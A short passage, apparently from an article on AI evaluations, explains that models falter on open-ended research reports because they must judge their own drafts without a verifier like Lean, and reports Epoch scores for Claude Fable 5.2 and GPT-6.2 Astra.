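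These models can reason at length, use tools and start again, so a lack of steps does not explain their failure. Lean rejects a faulty proof, so the model has to try again. With a research report, the model itself has to judge whether its first attempt is good enough, and a model that rates its own output above better work is likely to accept a poor one. Adding another call to the same model as a critic may only repeat the misjudgement.

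Training may improve this kind of work even without a verifier. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% in November, up from 65% for Fable 5.1 in October, though the two rounds may not be fully comparable. GPT-6.2 Astra stayed at 65%, although it roughly ties with Fable 5.2 on Epoch's index of standard benchmarks. Epoch dropped basic chart-making from its test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and it now partly automates that step in its daily work.
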